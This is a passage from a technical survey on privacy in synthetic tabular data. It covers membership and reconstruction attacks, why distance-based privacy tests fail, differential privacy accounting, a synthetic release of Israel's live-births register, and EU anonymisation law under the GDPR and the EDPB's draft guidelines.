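For the second step, suppose distance is the number of columns that differ, and the attacker submits the candidate with 100 copies of a row known to be at distance 3. If the reported average is 2.98, the candidate must be at distance 1, since (300 + 1)/101 ≈ 2.98. The attacker then has only one column left to correct.

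ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the training outliers, depending on the dataset and generator, and every record it reported as real was real. Training with differential privacy did not help, because the scores were computed from the training data without any noise. On a small version of the Adult census data, the attack recovered more than 95% of its targets even at ε = 0.1. It also recovered about 79% of the training records when the generator picked each column's value at random, so the records leaked through the scores, regardless of what the synthetic rows revealed.

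A hospital that publishes one table and withholds the scores avoids most of this risk. When Ganev and De Cristofaro limited the attacker to one table and its scores, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smallest dataset and none in the larger ones, and most of its guesses in the smallest dataset were wrong. A vendor could add noise to the scores, but every new table would then use more of the privacy budget. After the researchers contacted two vendors, one stopped offering privacy filters alongside differentially private training, and the other began offering differentially private training.

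### Do the scores predict attacks?

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the distance tests with shadow-model attacks in *The DCR Delusion*. They used three generators on three datasets and attacked 100 outliers in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic table passed all three tests. In the other two, at most 12% of the tables failed. The attacks worked just as well on the tables that passed as on the full set.

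Yao and colleagues then attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, the Adult data with BayNet, a version of PrivBayes without privacy noise. Every table passed, yet the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54 of those. They tested each record on 1,000 models, so chance would almost never produce an AUC of 0.6. Replacing the 5th percentile with any other percentile up to the 10th made no difference, and a record's AUC was unrelated to the average distance between the synthetic and real data.

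The distance tests missed the leak from the most exposed record in the study because they give every column similar weight, and this leak depended on one column. The record belonged to the only person in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When the training data included this person, 92% of the tables generated by a GAN contained that country. When the person was left out, none of the tables did, so the country's appearance alone revealed that the person was in the training data. The rows with this value differed from the person's record in other columns, and other synthetic rows were closer to it.

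Yao and colleagues also tested ten synthetic tables from each of two diffusion models. All 20 tables passed the distance test. For most of them, an attacker with only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of the training records without wrongly flagging anyone. However, each test included only 200 people from outside the training data, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

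*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), a comparison from a company that sells synthetic data, tested 11 generators on three datasets. It counted a risk as detected if a method scored above 50% in every repetition. The distance score detected a risk in 3 of 33 cases. A shadow-model attack on the most unusual record detected one in 19 of the 21 cases that were feasible to test. The table shows some of the results for the Adult dataset.

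| Generator | Distance score | ReMIA | Attack on the most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 76.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Synthpop | 56.6% | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 34.0% | 60.7% | 80.3% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.7% | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The distance score recognised the worst generator but gave no warning about PrivBayes at ε = 1,000, which was almost as easy to attack.

The shadow-model attack required 1,200 training runs per target, while ReMIA, the method Scassola and colleagues propose, needs only two. The hospital trains the same generator on two different groups of patients and produces a synthetic table from each. It then trains a classifier to tell the two tables apart and checks whether the classifier can also tell which group a real patient came from. If it can, the tables retain information about individual patients.

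ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of the 33 cases. Its scores correlated with those of attacks on typical records, but had almost no correlation (0.17) with those of attacks on the most unusual record. It is therefore a better measure of average leakage than the distance tests, but the hospital still could not use it to assess the risk to the 97-year-old.

### What the tests are good for

Distance tests do respond to copied rows. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* reports experiments that deliberately increased privacy risk by mixing real training records into a synthetic table, overfitting generators or raising ε, and most metrics reflected the added risk. This is consistent with the tests' failures elsewhere, because the leaks that Yao and colleagues found did not require copied rows. The tests will catch a script that exports the training file by mistake, but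 they would probably miss a fault such as noise that repeats on every run, because the rows still look normal.

The tests are also fast enough to use in practice. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators (2026)* gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and has no time to train shadow models before each release. Without faster tests, people may not test at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* cites a review of 92 papers on medical synthetic data, of which 78 included privacy as a purpose but only 39 used any method to quantify it.

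A hospital that runs such tests should first check that they can detect a leak. *CoRTeC (2026)*, which presents a differentially private method for tables, includes a positive control that passes off 900 real training rows as synthetic. If an attack cannot detect those rows, its low score on the synthetic data is not evidence of privacy.

Many organisations rely on tests because they find differentially private data too inaccurate. Differential privacy does reduce accuracy, but avoiding it does not remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy. Scassola and colleagues found that every generator without a significant measured risk produced poor-quality data. The loss of accuracy from differential privacy also varies by dataset. *Aim High, Stay Private (2025)* reports useful synthetic versions of behavioural health data from wearable devices and surveys, made with AIM. It calls ε = 5 fairly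 conservative because an attack on eight easily identifiable people failed at ε = 10. The failed attack is weak support for choosing ε = 5, since it relied only on distances.

### What an expert panel recommends

In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of privacy experts to rate proposed recommendations over three rounds. The panel agreed on ten of the final 11, including one that organisations should not use similarity metrics on their own to report privacy. Pilgram explains in slides of the same title that a row can resemble many patients without identifying any of them, and that a match on identifying details does not mean that the sensitive details match too.

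The panel preferred to measure what an attacker could learn about a person's membership or attributes. It recommended basing these measurements on the details an attacker is likely to know, rather than on every column. In the panel's simulations, including more columns lowered the measured membership risk on average. The "Holland-Netherlands" record suggests why, since 14 other columns obscured the one revealing column.

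Another recommendation was to measure the risk for all records instead of choosing a "vulnerable" group in advance. Results from Yao and colleagues support this. They first selected 100 outliers that seemed most at risk, but when they later attacked all 1,000 records, they found that this selection had missed many of the exposed ones.

The panel also warned about the F1 score, a common measure of membership attacks that combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of members found. If half the people tested are members, an attacker who always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.67. If one in ten is a member, the same useless attack scores 0.18. The panel therefore wants organisations to report the score relative to guessing. It remained uncertain about a proposed threshold of 0.2 for this relative score, so a hospital that follows the framework still has to decide how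 much risk to accept.

More controversially, the panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that differentially private data needs the same tests as other synthetic data. This position is sensible at ε = 10 but undervalues the guarantee at ε = 1, which limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Tests with planted records

Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines argue in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that a good metric should measure the success of a clearly defined attack, allow for different attack strategies and give separate results for outliers. The metric's uncertainty should be measurable, and its results should be comparable with ε. They report finding a successful attack for every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where open-source metrics with default settings rated the generator as safe.

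They recommend a method by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski that requires training the generator only once. The hospital invents, say, 100 patients, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. After generating the synthetic table, the hospital has an attacker guess which canaries were in the training data. Under a guarantee of ε = 1 (and δ = 0), the attacker can guess at most 73% correctly on average. If the attacker gets 90 of the 100 right, the generator almost certainly does not satisfy that guarantee.

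Ordinary canaries measure average risk, while canaries designed to exploit a particular generator come closer to measuring the worst case. Haney and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful with these designed canaries. No single attack was best for every generator, so they recommend running many. Later research has shown that even then, a one-run test can miss attacks that repeated runs would detect.

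This method tests the generator, because the hospital has to plant the canaries before training. For a table that already exists, Haney and colleagues suggest using real patients from the training and holdout sets as canaries. The attacker then guesses which set each patient came from. But the hospital can't design these canaries, and the researchers found that few attacks succeeded in this setting unless they exploited a known quirk of the generator.

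### Plausible deniability

Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter (2017), in *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis*, check each synthetic row before release, using information that the finished table does not contain. Their generator M takes a real record as its seed and randomly changes some of its values to make a synthetic row y. The row may be released only if at least k real records, including the seed, could have produced it with similar probability. For any two of those records, dᵢ and dⱼ,

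1/γ ≤ Pr[M(dᵢ) = y] / Pr[M(dⱼ) = y] ≤ γ.

With γ = 2, the program sorts probabilities into ranges that halve each time (1 to 1/2, 1/2 to 1/4, and so on). Suppose a row about a 60-year-old with pneumonia had a probability of 0.003 given its seed. That probability falls between 1/512 and 1/256, so the program counts the patients whose records would also have produced the row with a probability in that range. If k = 50 and there are 80 such patients, it releases the row. It would discard the near-copy of the 97-year-old's record, because only one patient's record could plausibly have produced it.

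The check can itself reveal who is in the data. Suppose the program releases a row only if at least 50 patients could have produced it, and exactly 50 could, including Mary. Without her, the program would not release the row. An outsider who knows about the other 49 and sees the row learns that Mary was a patient.

Bindschaedler and colleagues fix this by adding fresh Laplace noise with scale 1/ε₀ to the threshold k each time. They prove that the program then satisfies differential privacy for one synthetic row, with

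ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t) and δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t)),

where t can be any whole number from 1 to k − 1. With k = 50, γ = 2, ε₀ = 1 and t = 38, this gives ε ≈ 1.05 and δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶.

Adding Mary's record can make a row more likely because the program may choose her record as the seed and because her record raises the count of plausible seeds by one. If at least t other patients are in her range, the first effect multiplies the probability by at most 1 + γ/t, and the noise limits the second to a factor of e^ε₀. If fewer than t are in her range, the row passes only when the noise lowers the threshold by more than k − t, and δ covers the small probability of that. The random threshold therefore gives a guarantee for the whole procedure of choosing a seed, generating a row and deciding whether to release it, while the fixed threshold only checked a property of the row.

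Each further row adds to the privacy loss. With zCDP accounting, releasing 1,000 rows at a total of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require a k of about 600. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, the program could release only rows that most of the patients' records might have produced. The method suits much larger datasets, such as the US survey of 3.1 million records that Bindschaedler and colleagues used. A classifier trained on their synthetic data was 75.3% accurate, compared with 80.4% for one trained on real data.

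The theorem protects only the patients used as seeds. The generator also has to learn how columns are related, so Bindschaedler and colleagues train it with differential privacy on a separate part of the data. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues, 2023) reports that plausible deniability has seen little use in practice. It applies only to generators that start from a real record, which excludes GANs, VAEs and most other common types.

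## Which privacy notion fits which release?

The right notion of privacy depends on what an outsider receives and what they must not learn. The table combines the four forms of release with four kinds of secret: whether Mary is in the data, a fact about Mary such as her diagnosis, a fact that a group such as a family shares, and a fact about the dataset as a whole.

| Release | Mary's membership | Mary's diagnosis | A group's secret | A fact about the whole dataset |
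|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Algorithm-level DP, because outsiders can inspect every parameter | Algorithm-level DP, converted into a limit on correct guesses, because some guesses succeed without her data | Algorithm-level DP with the group as the unit, because several members' records may contain the secret | Summary statistic privacy, applied before training, because the weights would otherwise encode the fact |
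| Query access | Algorithm-level DP, because a chosen seed can reveal as much as the weights | The same, with the conversion, because users can request people like Mary | The same, with the group as the unit, because users can request records like the group's | Summary statistic privacy, applied before training, because users can measure the fact with repeated queries |
| Unlimited random samples | Algorithm-level DP, because better output-level bounds exist only for a few simple models | The same, with the conversion, because samples reveal how the model links diagnoses to other details | The same, with the group as the unit, because the group's combined effect is easier to detect | Summary statistic privacy, because a large sample gives the fact almost exactly |
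| One fixed dataset | Output-level DP if a proof exists, because the model stays hidden; otherwise algorithm-level DP | The same, with the conversion, because an attacker may already have a good guess | The same, with the group as the unit, because hiding the model does not separate the members' records | Summary statistic privacy, because even a modest sample gives a good estimate |

Differential privacy fills most of the table because it limits whatever an attacker might try to learn from one person's record. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* shows that, for a fixed dataset, hiding the model and the seeds can improve on the model's own guarantee, but only for simple generators. The table omits average-case membership bounds and distance tests because neither limits what an outsider can learn about a particular patient.

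### Facts about the whole dataset

Differential privacy is designed to preserve facts about large groups, but some organisations want to hide those facts. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud provider that shares server performance records but treats its mix of server types as a business secret. Suppose 30% of its 100,000 servers are of one type. At ε = 0.5, the noise that hides a single server changes this share by only about 0.003 percentage points. More generally, the noise in a typical DP histogram averages to zero, so anyone can still estimate the mean of the data without bias.

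Under summary statistic privacy, the data holder chooses a secret, such as the mean of a column. The privacy risk is the highest probability that an attacker who sees the release can guess the secret to within a chosen tolerance. Protecting the secret distorts the data, and this distortion is measured as the largest Wasserstein distance between the real and released distributions.

Lin and colleagues propose a quantization mechanism, which sorts the possible values of the secret into bins and reveals only the bin. Suppose a video company wants to hide its mean daily traffic. Outsiders consider every value from 0 to 100,000 viewers equally likely, and a guess within 1,000 counts as correct, so before the release they have a 2% chance of guessing correctly. The company divides the range into bins 10,000 wide and shifts its data so that the mean falls in the middle of its bin. Outsiders then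 have a 20% chance, and the shift is at most 5,000 viewers. Doubling the bin width halves that chance but doubles the largest shift. In most of the cases that Lin and colleagues analysed, this trade-off is within a factor of about three of the best possible, provided the bins are small compared with the full range.

A stricter definition could require any two distributions with different means to produce similar releases. The company would then have to hide the spread as well, because two such distributions may also differ in their spread. Two earlier notions, attribute privacy and distribution privacy, have related problems and can require much more noise when an organisation releases a whole dataset.

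Summary statistic privacy depends on what outsiders believed beforehand, and it does not protect individuals. If the company shifted its real records and published them, an outsider who knew one original value could work out the shift and then the secret mean. A hospital that wants to protect both its patients and its average bill also needs differential privacy. The differential privacy accounting has to include the choice of bin, because one patient's bill could move the mean into the next bin.

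### From ε to the success of an attack

Hospital managers and regulators usually want to know how likely an attacker is to identify a patient or infer a diagnosis, and ε does not tell them directly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derive one bound for all three risks in the title:

success ≤ 1 − f(b).

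The baseline b is the attacker's best chance of success without the release. The value f(x) is the smallest share of members that a membership attack can miss at a false positive rate of x, so 1 − f(x) is the highest true positive rate it can reach.

A membership bound also limits attribute inference. Suppose an attacker uses the hospital's synthetic data to guess Mary's diagnosis. If the hospital had left out her record, the data would contain nothing specific to her, and the guess would be right with probability at most b. Under the membership bound, including her record can raise the probability of any event from x to at most 1 − f(x). Because 1 − f is concave, averaging over the diagnoses she might have preserves this bound, so the guess is right with probability at most 1 − f(b). The same argument applies if the attacker tries to reconstruct her record or find a description that fits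 only her, and it holds even if the attacker knows every other patient's record.

A single pair (ε, δ) gives one version of f, but the full curve for a particular kind of noise often gives a much lower limit. For Gaussian noise,

1 − f(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares the two limits at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Baseline b | ε = 1, from the pair | ε = 1, from the Gaussian curve | ε = 10, from the pair | ε = 10, from the Gaussian curve |
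|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.028% | 0.022% | Over 99.99% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | Over 99.99% | 29% |
| 50% | 82% | 58% | Over 99.99% | 96% |

At ε = 10, the pair alone gives practically no protection, but the curve still limits attackers who start with little information. Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro describe a similar gap in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published in June 2026 by SYNTHIA, a European health data project. In one setting with Gaussian noise, the standard conversion put the risk at 99%, compared with 26% under their method.

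More precise limits let an organisation add less noise at the same risk. Kulynych and colleagues reduced the noise by about 20% when training a text classifier, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 70%.

They also analysed the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points, but their calculation limits the increase to 52. That maximum applies to an attacker whose chance starts at about 24% and could rise to 76%.

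The result depends heavily on the baseline. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper reports that the success rate rises by less than 0.001 percentage points. Its formula does not seem to give such a low number. With a baseline of 0.01%, the formula limits the success rate to about 1.1%, roughly a hundredfold increase. An attacker who guesses that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time. Against that baseline, even publishing everyone's real record could add only 0.01 percentage points, although it would expose every person who has the disease.

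Kulynych and colleagues themselves warn that organisations could make a release look safer by choosing too low a baseline. They suggest modelling realistic attackers, such as a journalist who knows a patient's age and sex, and using the worst case over all baselines for high-risk releases such as public models.

### The privacy loss of one patient

Standard differential privacy covers the worst combination of dataset, person and output. Per-instance differential privacy, from Wang's *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017), fixes the dataset and the person. Wei and colleagues used it for their patient-by-patient bounds. Suppose a hospital publishes the mean of 1,000 blood test results, each between −4 and 4, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.001. If Mary's result is 4 and the other 999 average 0, her record moves the mean by 0.004, which gives ρ = 0.008. A patient with a result of 0.1 in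 her place would move the mean by only 0.0001, and that patient's ρ would be 1,600 times smaller.

Even a single figure of this kind can leak private information. If the hospital told Mary that her ρ was exactly 0.008, she could calculate that her record had moved the mean by 0.004, and then work out the exact mean that the noise was supposed to hide. Wang therefore recommends keeping such figures as a confidential certificate, not shared even with the people in the data. Wang also advises against setting the noise to reach a target per-instance loss, because the amount of noise would then depend on the private data.

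Ex-post differential privacy measures the loss for the output that the program actually produced. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, combine the two ideas, fixing the dataset, the person and the output, and show how the resulting figure can leak. Suppose 300 patients have diabetes and the hospital publishes a noisy count of 307.3, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. A woman with diabetes who has never visited the hospital asks for her ex-post loss. Her record would have raised the count by 1, so for a true count q the loss is

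|2 × 307.3 − 2q − 1| / (2 × 10²) = 0.068.

Solving for q gives 300 or 313.6. Only 300 is a whole number, so she learns the exact count even though the hospital protected it with ε ≈ 0.48.

Redberg and Wang propose publishing a differentially private function that lets anyone enter their own record and receive an estimated upper limit on their privacy loss. The function does not use anyone else's data directly, so people cannot defeat it by comparing answers. Redberg and Wang developed it for models such as logistic regression, with noise added to the training objective, and it does not extend directly to a neural network generator.

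### A hospital that publishes one table and deletes the model

An output-level guarantee describes this release most closely. But nobody has proved a useful one for most generators, so the hospital should train with an algorithm-level guarantee and rely on post-processing to extend it to the published table. The privacy accounting has to cover every use of the patient records, including estimating column ranges, tuning and choosing which table to publish. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that erasing the model reduces the opportunities for attack, since nobody can query it afterwards, but erasing it does not reduce the proven ε.

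If the hospital has an output-level guarantee, a leaked model backup or seed record would void it. For the generator whose mean is drawn once, such a leak would raise the ε of a table of 1,000 synthetic results from 0.87 to 1.25.

Deleting the model also increases the privacy loss from releasing a second table. If the hospital keeps the model hidden and generates another 1,000 results from it, the two tables together have ε ≈ 1.01. If it has deleted the model, it must train again on the same patients, and the total ε is 1.25.

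Rubin proposed publishing several synthetic datasets at once. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* (2019) explains that a hospital doing this normally has to divide its privacy budget, ε, among the datasets. The hospital can avoid this by drawing them all from one model trained with differential privacy, but the differences between the datasets will then not reflect the noise added in training.

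### A vendor that sells query access

A vendor whose customers choose their own seeds or prompts needs an algorithm-level guarantee, which holds for any number of queries, even if customers pool the outputs. Private prediction is an alternative, but all customers must then share one privacy budget, because separate budgets would fail if two customers compared results.

Frequent retraining is the main threat to the vendor's guarantee. Suppose the vendor updates the model every month on largely the same patients, each time with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a patient included every month, the cumulative ε is about 3.6 after one year and 8.8 after five. An update without DP would void the guarantee immediately, and so would a feature that computes quality scores from the real records without noise. If a customer adapts the shared model to its own patients' data, those patients also need protection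 from the other customers.

If the vendor also wants to hide which hospitals supplied the data, it would have to treat each hospital's entire dataset as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning a language model with DP typically requires at least tens of thousands of records, which here would mean more hospitals than almost any vendor could recruit. The vendor can state a strong guarantee for single patients and a weaker one for larger groups, but the group guarantee would be meaningless for a hospital with thousands of patients.

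### An agency that issues a new dataset each year

Most research assumes that an organisation generates synthetic data once, as *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* (2024) notes. An agency that releases data every year needs a privacy guarantee that covers the whole series, because an outsider can compare one year's data with the next.

If the agency surveys the same people every year, it should set a total budget and a final year in advance. A total of ε = 5 over ten years, at δ = 10⁻⁵, allows ρ ≈ 0.045 a year, or ε ≈ 1.5 for each release on its own. Someone who takes part in only three of the years has a total of ε ≈ 2.6. If the agency continues at the same rate for another ten years, people who take part in all twenty reach ε ≈ 7.3. A corrected version of an old dataset also adds to the total if the agency uses the real records again, because it cannot withdraw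 the copies already downloaded.

Some registers add new people each year, and the agency may want each synthetic dataset to cover everyone so far. Retraining on the full register would use the oldest records every time. Methods for continual release avoid much of this reuse. For counts, a standard technique adds noise once to the total for each single year, pair of years, block of four and so on, and combines these totals as needed. Over eight years, each record contributes to four noisy totals instead of eight. *Online Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) extends continual release from counts to a broader class of statistics and produces a new synthetic dataset at every step, with no fixed end date.

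These methods suit registers in which each person has one record. If a person can have several records, the agency has to limit that person's total contribution, as the hospital does for patients with several stays.

### Israel's register of live births

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of 165,915 single births from 2014, with ε = 9.98 and δ = 0. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with ministry staff and outside researchers. The ministry insisted on a table of individual records and on checking its quality before publication. Checking a finished dataset against the real one uses private data, so Hod and Canetti included the checks in the privacy accounting:

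1. Choose a configuration at random, such as the generator's settings and the width of the age groups.
2. Train a generator with ε = 4 and produce a candidate dataset.
3. Compare the candidate with the real data on eight acceptance criteria, adding noise with a total ε of 0.99.
4. If the candidate meets all eight, publish it with the noisy results. Otherwise discard it and start again.

The table shows five of the criteria.

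| Criterion | Limit | Published result | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count, as a share of all records | 1% | 0.44% | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio between real and synthetic counts in one column | 1.4 | 1.284 | 0.30 |
| Largest error in mean birth weight, overall or within a group | 100 g | 28.6 g | 0.17 |
| Largest error in a regression coefficient | 30 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic records without a similar real record | 5% | 3.9% | 0.01 |

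One attempt has ε = 4.99, and under ordinary composition ten attempts would have ε = 49.9. Hod and Canetti used a method by Liu and Talwar that limits the total ε to twice that of one attempt, however many attempts fail. The probability of publishing a particular dataset is the probability that one attempt produces it and passes, divided by the probability that an attempt passes at all. One birth can raise the numerator by a factor of at most e^4.99 and lower the denominator by at most the same factor, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^9.98. The limit holds only if the ministry keeps the failed candidates and their results secret.

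The program could have run forever if no configuration was good enough. Hod and Canetti therefore tested configurations on public US birth records and kept those with at least a 10% chance of passing. All the configurations they kept used PrivBayes.

The criterion about similar records arose because officials worried that researchers would regard synthetic data as "fake". It pairs each synthetic record with a different real one that has the same month, sex and number of previous births, and nearly the same values in the other fields. A distance test might flag these required close matches as a privacy risk, but the DP guarantee holds regardless. Officials also refused to publish any unique row, even a synthetic one, so the program removed some rare rows and duplicated others, using only the synthetic data. Hod and Canetti call this "face privacy" and do not count it as protection.

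As Hod and Canetti acknowledge, the formal guarantee is weak, since one birth can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 21,600. In their tests on US data, ε ≤ 1 did not produce data of adequate quality, so they chose a total ε below 10, in the middle of the range for past releases. They also withheld the generator, partly because the software's handling of decimal numbers might have weakened the guarantee.

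The privacy accounting did not cover some decisions. One author and one official looked at the raw data before adding to the rules for removing implausible records, and the ministry treated the number of remaining records as public. After the release, Hod and Canetti realised that they could have saved 0.43 of the total ε by running the regression on the real data once, before the first attempt. Repeating the process to do this would have exceeded the budget.

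The guarantee applies to one birth, so a mother who gave birth twice in 2014 has ε = 19.96. The ministry regards the dataset as a pilot and expects to release more columns and more recent years. New columns for 2014 would reuse the same births and add to their ε. Datasets for other years would cover different newborns but some of the same mothers. If each release used the same budget, a mother who gave birth in three of the years would have a total ε of about 30.

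## How does data protection law judge the model and its output?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people and does not apply to anonymous data. If the hospital's synthetic table is anonymous, researchers can copy it and combine it with other data without a legal basis under the GDPR. If it is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it, and recipients take on legal duties too. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous.

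The GDPR applies when the hospital trains a generator on patient records, because that training is processing of personal data. Whether the trained model and the synthetic table are anonymous is a separate question, and the answer can differ between them. A model that has memorised patient records may be personal data even if a small table drawn from it is anonymous.

### Anonymous for whom?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026. It took comments until 30 October and had not published a final version by early December.

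Under the draft, data is personal if it relates to someone whom an outsider could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". The outsider can identify someone without knowing their name, by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes different treatment possible. Data is not personal if the chance of this is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero, given the cost, the time, the available technology and other information the outsider could obtain.

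Whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The Board takes this from *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Suppose the hospital sends patient records to a university that has no realistic way of connecting them to anyone. If the university decides for itself how to use the records, they can be anonymous for the university while remaining personal data for the hospital. The Court also held that the duty to inform people about who will receive their data depends on whether the data was personal for the organisation that collected it. The hospital may therefore have to tell patients about the university even if the university cannot identify them.

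A company that runs the generator on the hospital's instructions can't use this argument. It acts for the hospital, so any data that is personal for the hospital is also personal for the company.

A published table must be anonymous for everyone likely to obtain it. In a case about a press release, the Court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because a press release is meant for journalists. The Board's list of possible intruders also includes neighbours, rogue employees, intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case.

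The law may still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data in a planned reform of EU digital law. The final text had yet to be negotiated.

### The three criteria

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

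| Criterion | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | A unique combination of values that relates to a single person |
| No Linkage | Matching a record with information about the same person in another dataset |
| No Inference | A conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the population |

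The No Record Isolation criterion suits real records better than synthetic ones. If a program picked 1,000 rows at random from the hospital's 150 million possible combinations, almost every row would be unique, even though the program had never used a patient's record. A unique row fails the criterion only if it relates to a single patient, and nobody can tell from the row alone whether it does. Israel's Ministry of Health avoided this problem by publishing no unique rows in its synthetic birth records.

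The Board discusses synthetic data and AI models mainly under No Inference. Both represent correlations in the original records, so someone who already knows a few facts about a patient might be able to infer another. Inferring that a person's record was in the original data counts as well. In the Board's example, the original data came from a rowing club. An outsider works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex's record was in the original data, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club.

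Data does not become personal because someone can infer facts about the population from it. This applies to Mary, the smoker whose premiums rose after a medical study. The Board gives a similar example of a bank that uses anonymised loan records to predict that a new applicant will default. The applicant was never in the records, so this inference does not make the records personal data. But the prediction is personal data, and the GDPR governs what the bank does with it.

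### A test that resembles differential privacy

The hospital should ideally trace how an outsider would reach an inference to find out whether it relies on a patient's record. When the process is too opaque for that, the EDPB suggests comparing the output made from the full dataset with the output made without the patient's records (A(D) and A(D′) in a footnote, where A is the anonymisation process). If an inference about the patient works equally well with both, it comes from the population and not from the patient's data.

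Differential privacy uses almost the same comparison, although the Board does not name it in this passage or set a numerical limit on how far the two versions may differ. The Board removes all data about John Smith, so the matching guarantee must cover all of a patient's rows, not just one. The Board also assumes that outsiders may know how the anonymisation process works, as differential privacy does.

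The Board's comparison does not account for chance. It treats an inference that works only with the patient's record as clear proof that the output relies on that record, but a generator produces a different table on every run. For example, the program that fills 1,000 rows at random from 10,000 combinations, without using any patient data, has an 8.6% chance of including Mary's combination in the table made "with" her record and not in the one made "without" it. In that case, a hospital that compared only these two tables would see a leak where none exists. In other cases, it could miss a real one. The hospital needs many runs of each kind, as in a shadow-model attack, or a proof about the probabilities.

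### Can the hospital count on secrecy?

The hospital can apply the three criteria in two ways. Under the EDPB's contextual approach, it examines what each possible recipient could realistically do. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences in access, information and resources, and assumes that if a method of identification exists, someone can use it. This may lead the hospital to treat anonymous data as personal, but it makes the opposite mistake less likely. The simplified approach is voluntary, and others cannot use it to prove that the hospital's data is personal.

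An algorithm-level guarantee fits the simplified approach because it holds no matter what an outsider knows, even if they have the model. The hospital can rely on an output-level guarantee only under the contextual approach, because that guarantee depends on what outsiders can access.

The Board cautiously accepts arguments based on limited access. Contract terms can support technical measures but cannot replace them, since the parties may change or ignore them. A vendor therefore can't make a model that reveals personal data anonymous by forbidding customers to attack it. The Board also warns against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify the patients, because motives are hard to prove and can change. If outsiders obtain the hidden model, the hospital has to reassess the table and work out whether it must report a data breach.

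Withholding the table from certain people does not stop others from using what those people know to identify someone in it. For example, Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that relatives' genetic information can help someone identify a person in a genomic dataset even if no relative receives the dataset.

The argument that attacks cost too much is also becoming weaker. The Board considers most documented attacks affordable and expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. Even an attack that needs thousands of training runs can take less than a day on one server, so a hospital would struggle to argue that it requires disproportionate effort.

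A single identifiable patient brings the whole table under the GDPR, unless the hospital handles that patient's data separately. Average attack scores and 5th percentiles therefore cannot show that a table is anonymous. However, an attack succeeds only if the outsider can tell which guesses are right. In another of the Board's examples, someone infers employees' salaries from a large dataset and gets one right but cannot tell whose, and the Board does not consider this a successful attack. This is another reason to measure attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

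### When is a model anonymous?

Once final, the 2026 draft will replace a 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The 2014 opinion rated common techniques against three risks: singling out, linkability and inference. A summary of the ratings in WSGR Data Advisor's *Personal data anonymization and pseudonymization in the EU* (2015) shows that differential privacy was the only technique without a definite remaining risk. It was rated "may not" for all three, so whether each risk remained depended on how an organisation used the technique.

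In December 2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Direct extraction matters most when the hospital publishes the weights, and extraction through queries matters most when it offers query access. Authorities judge each model separately, and Velli (2024) notes that the organisation responsible for the model must supply the evidence of anonymity.

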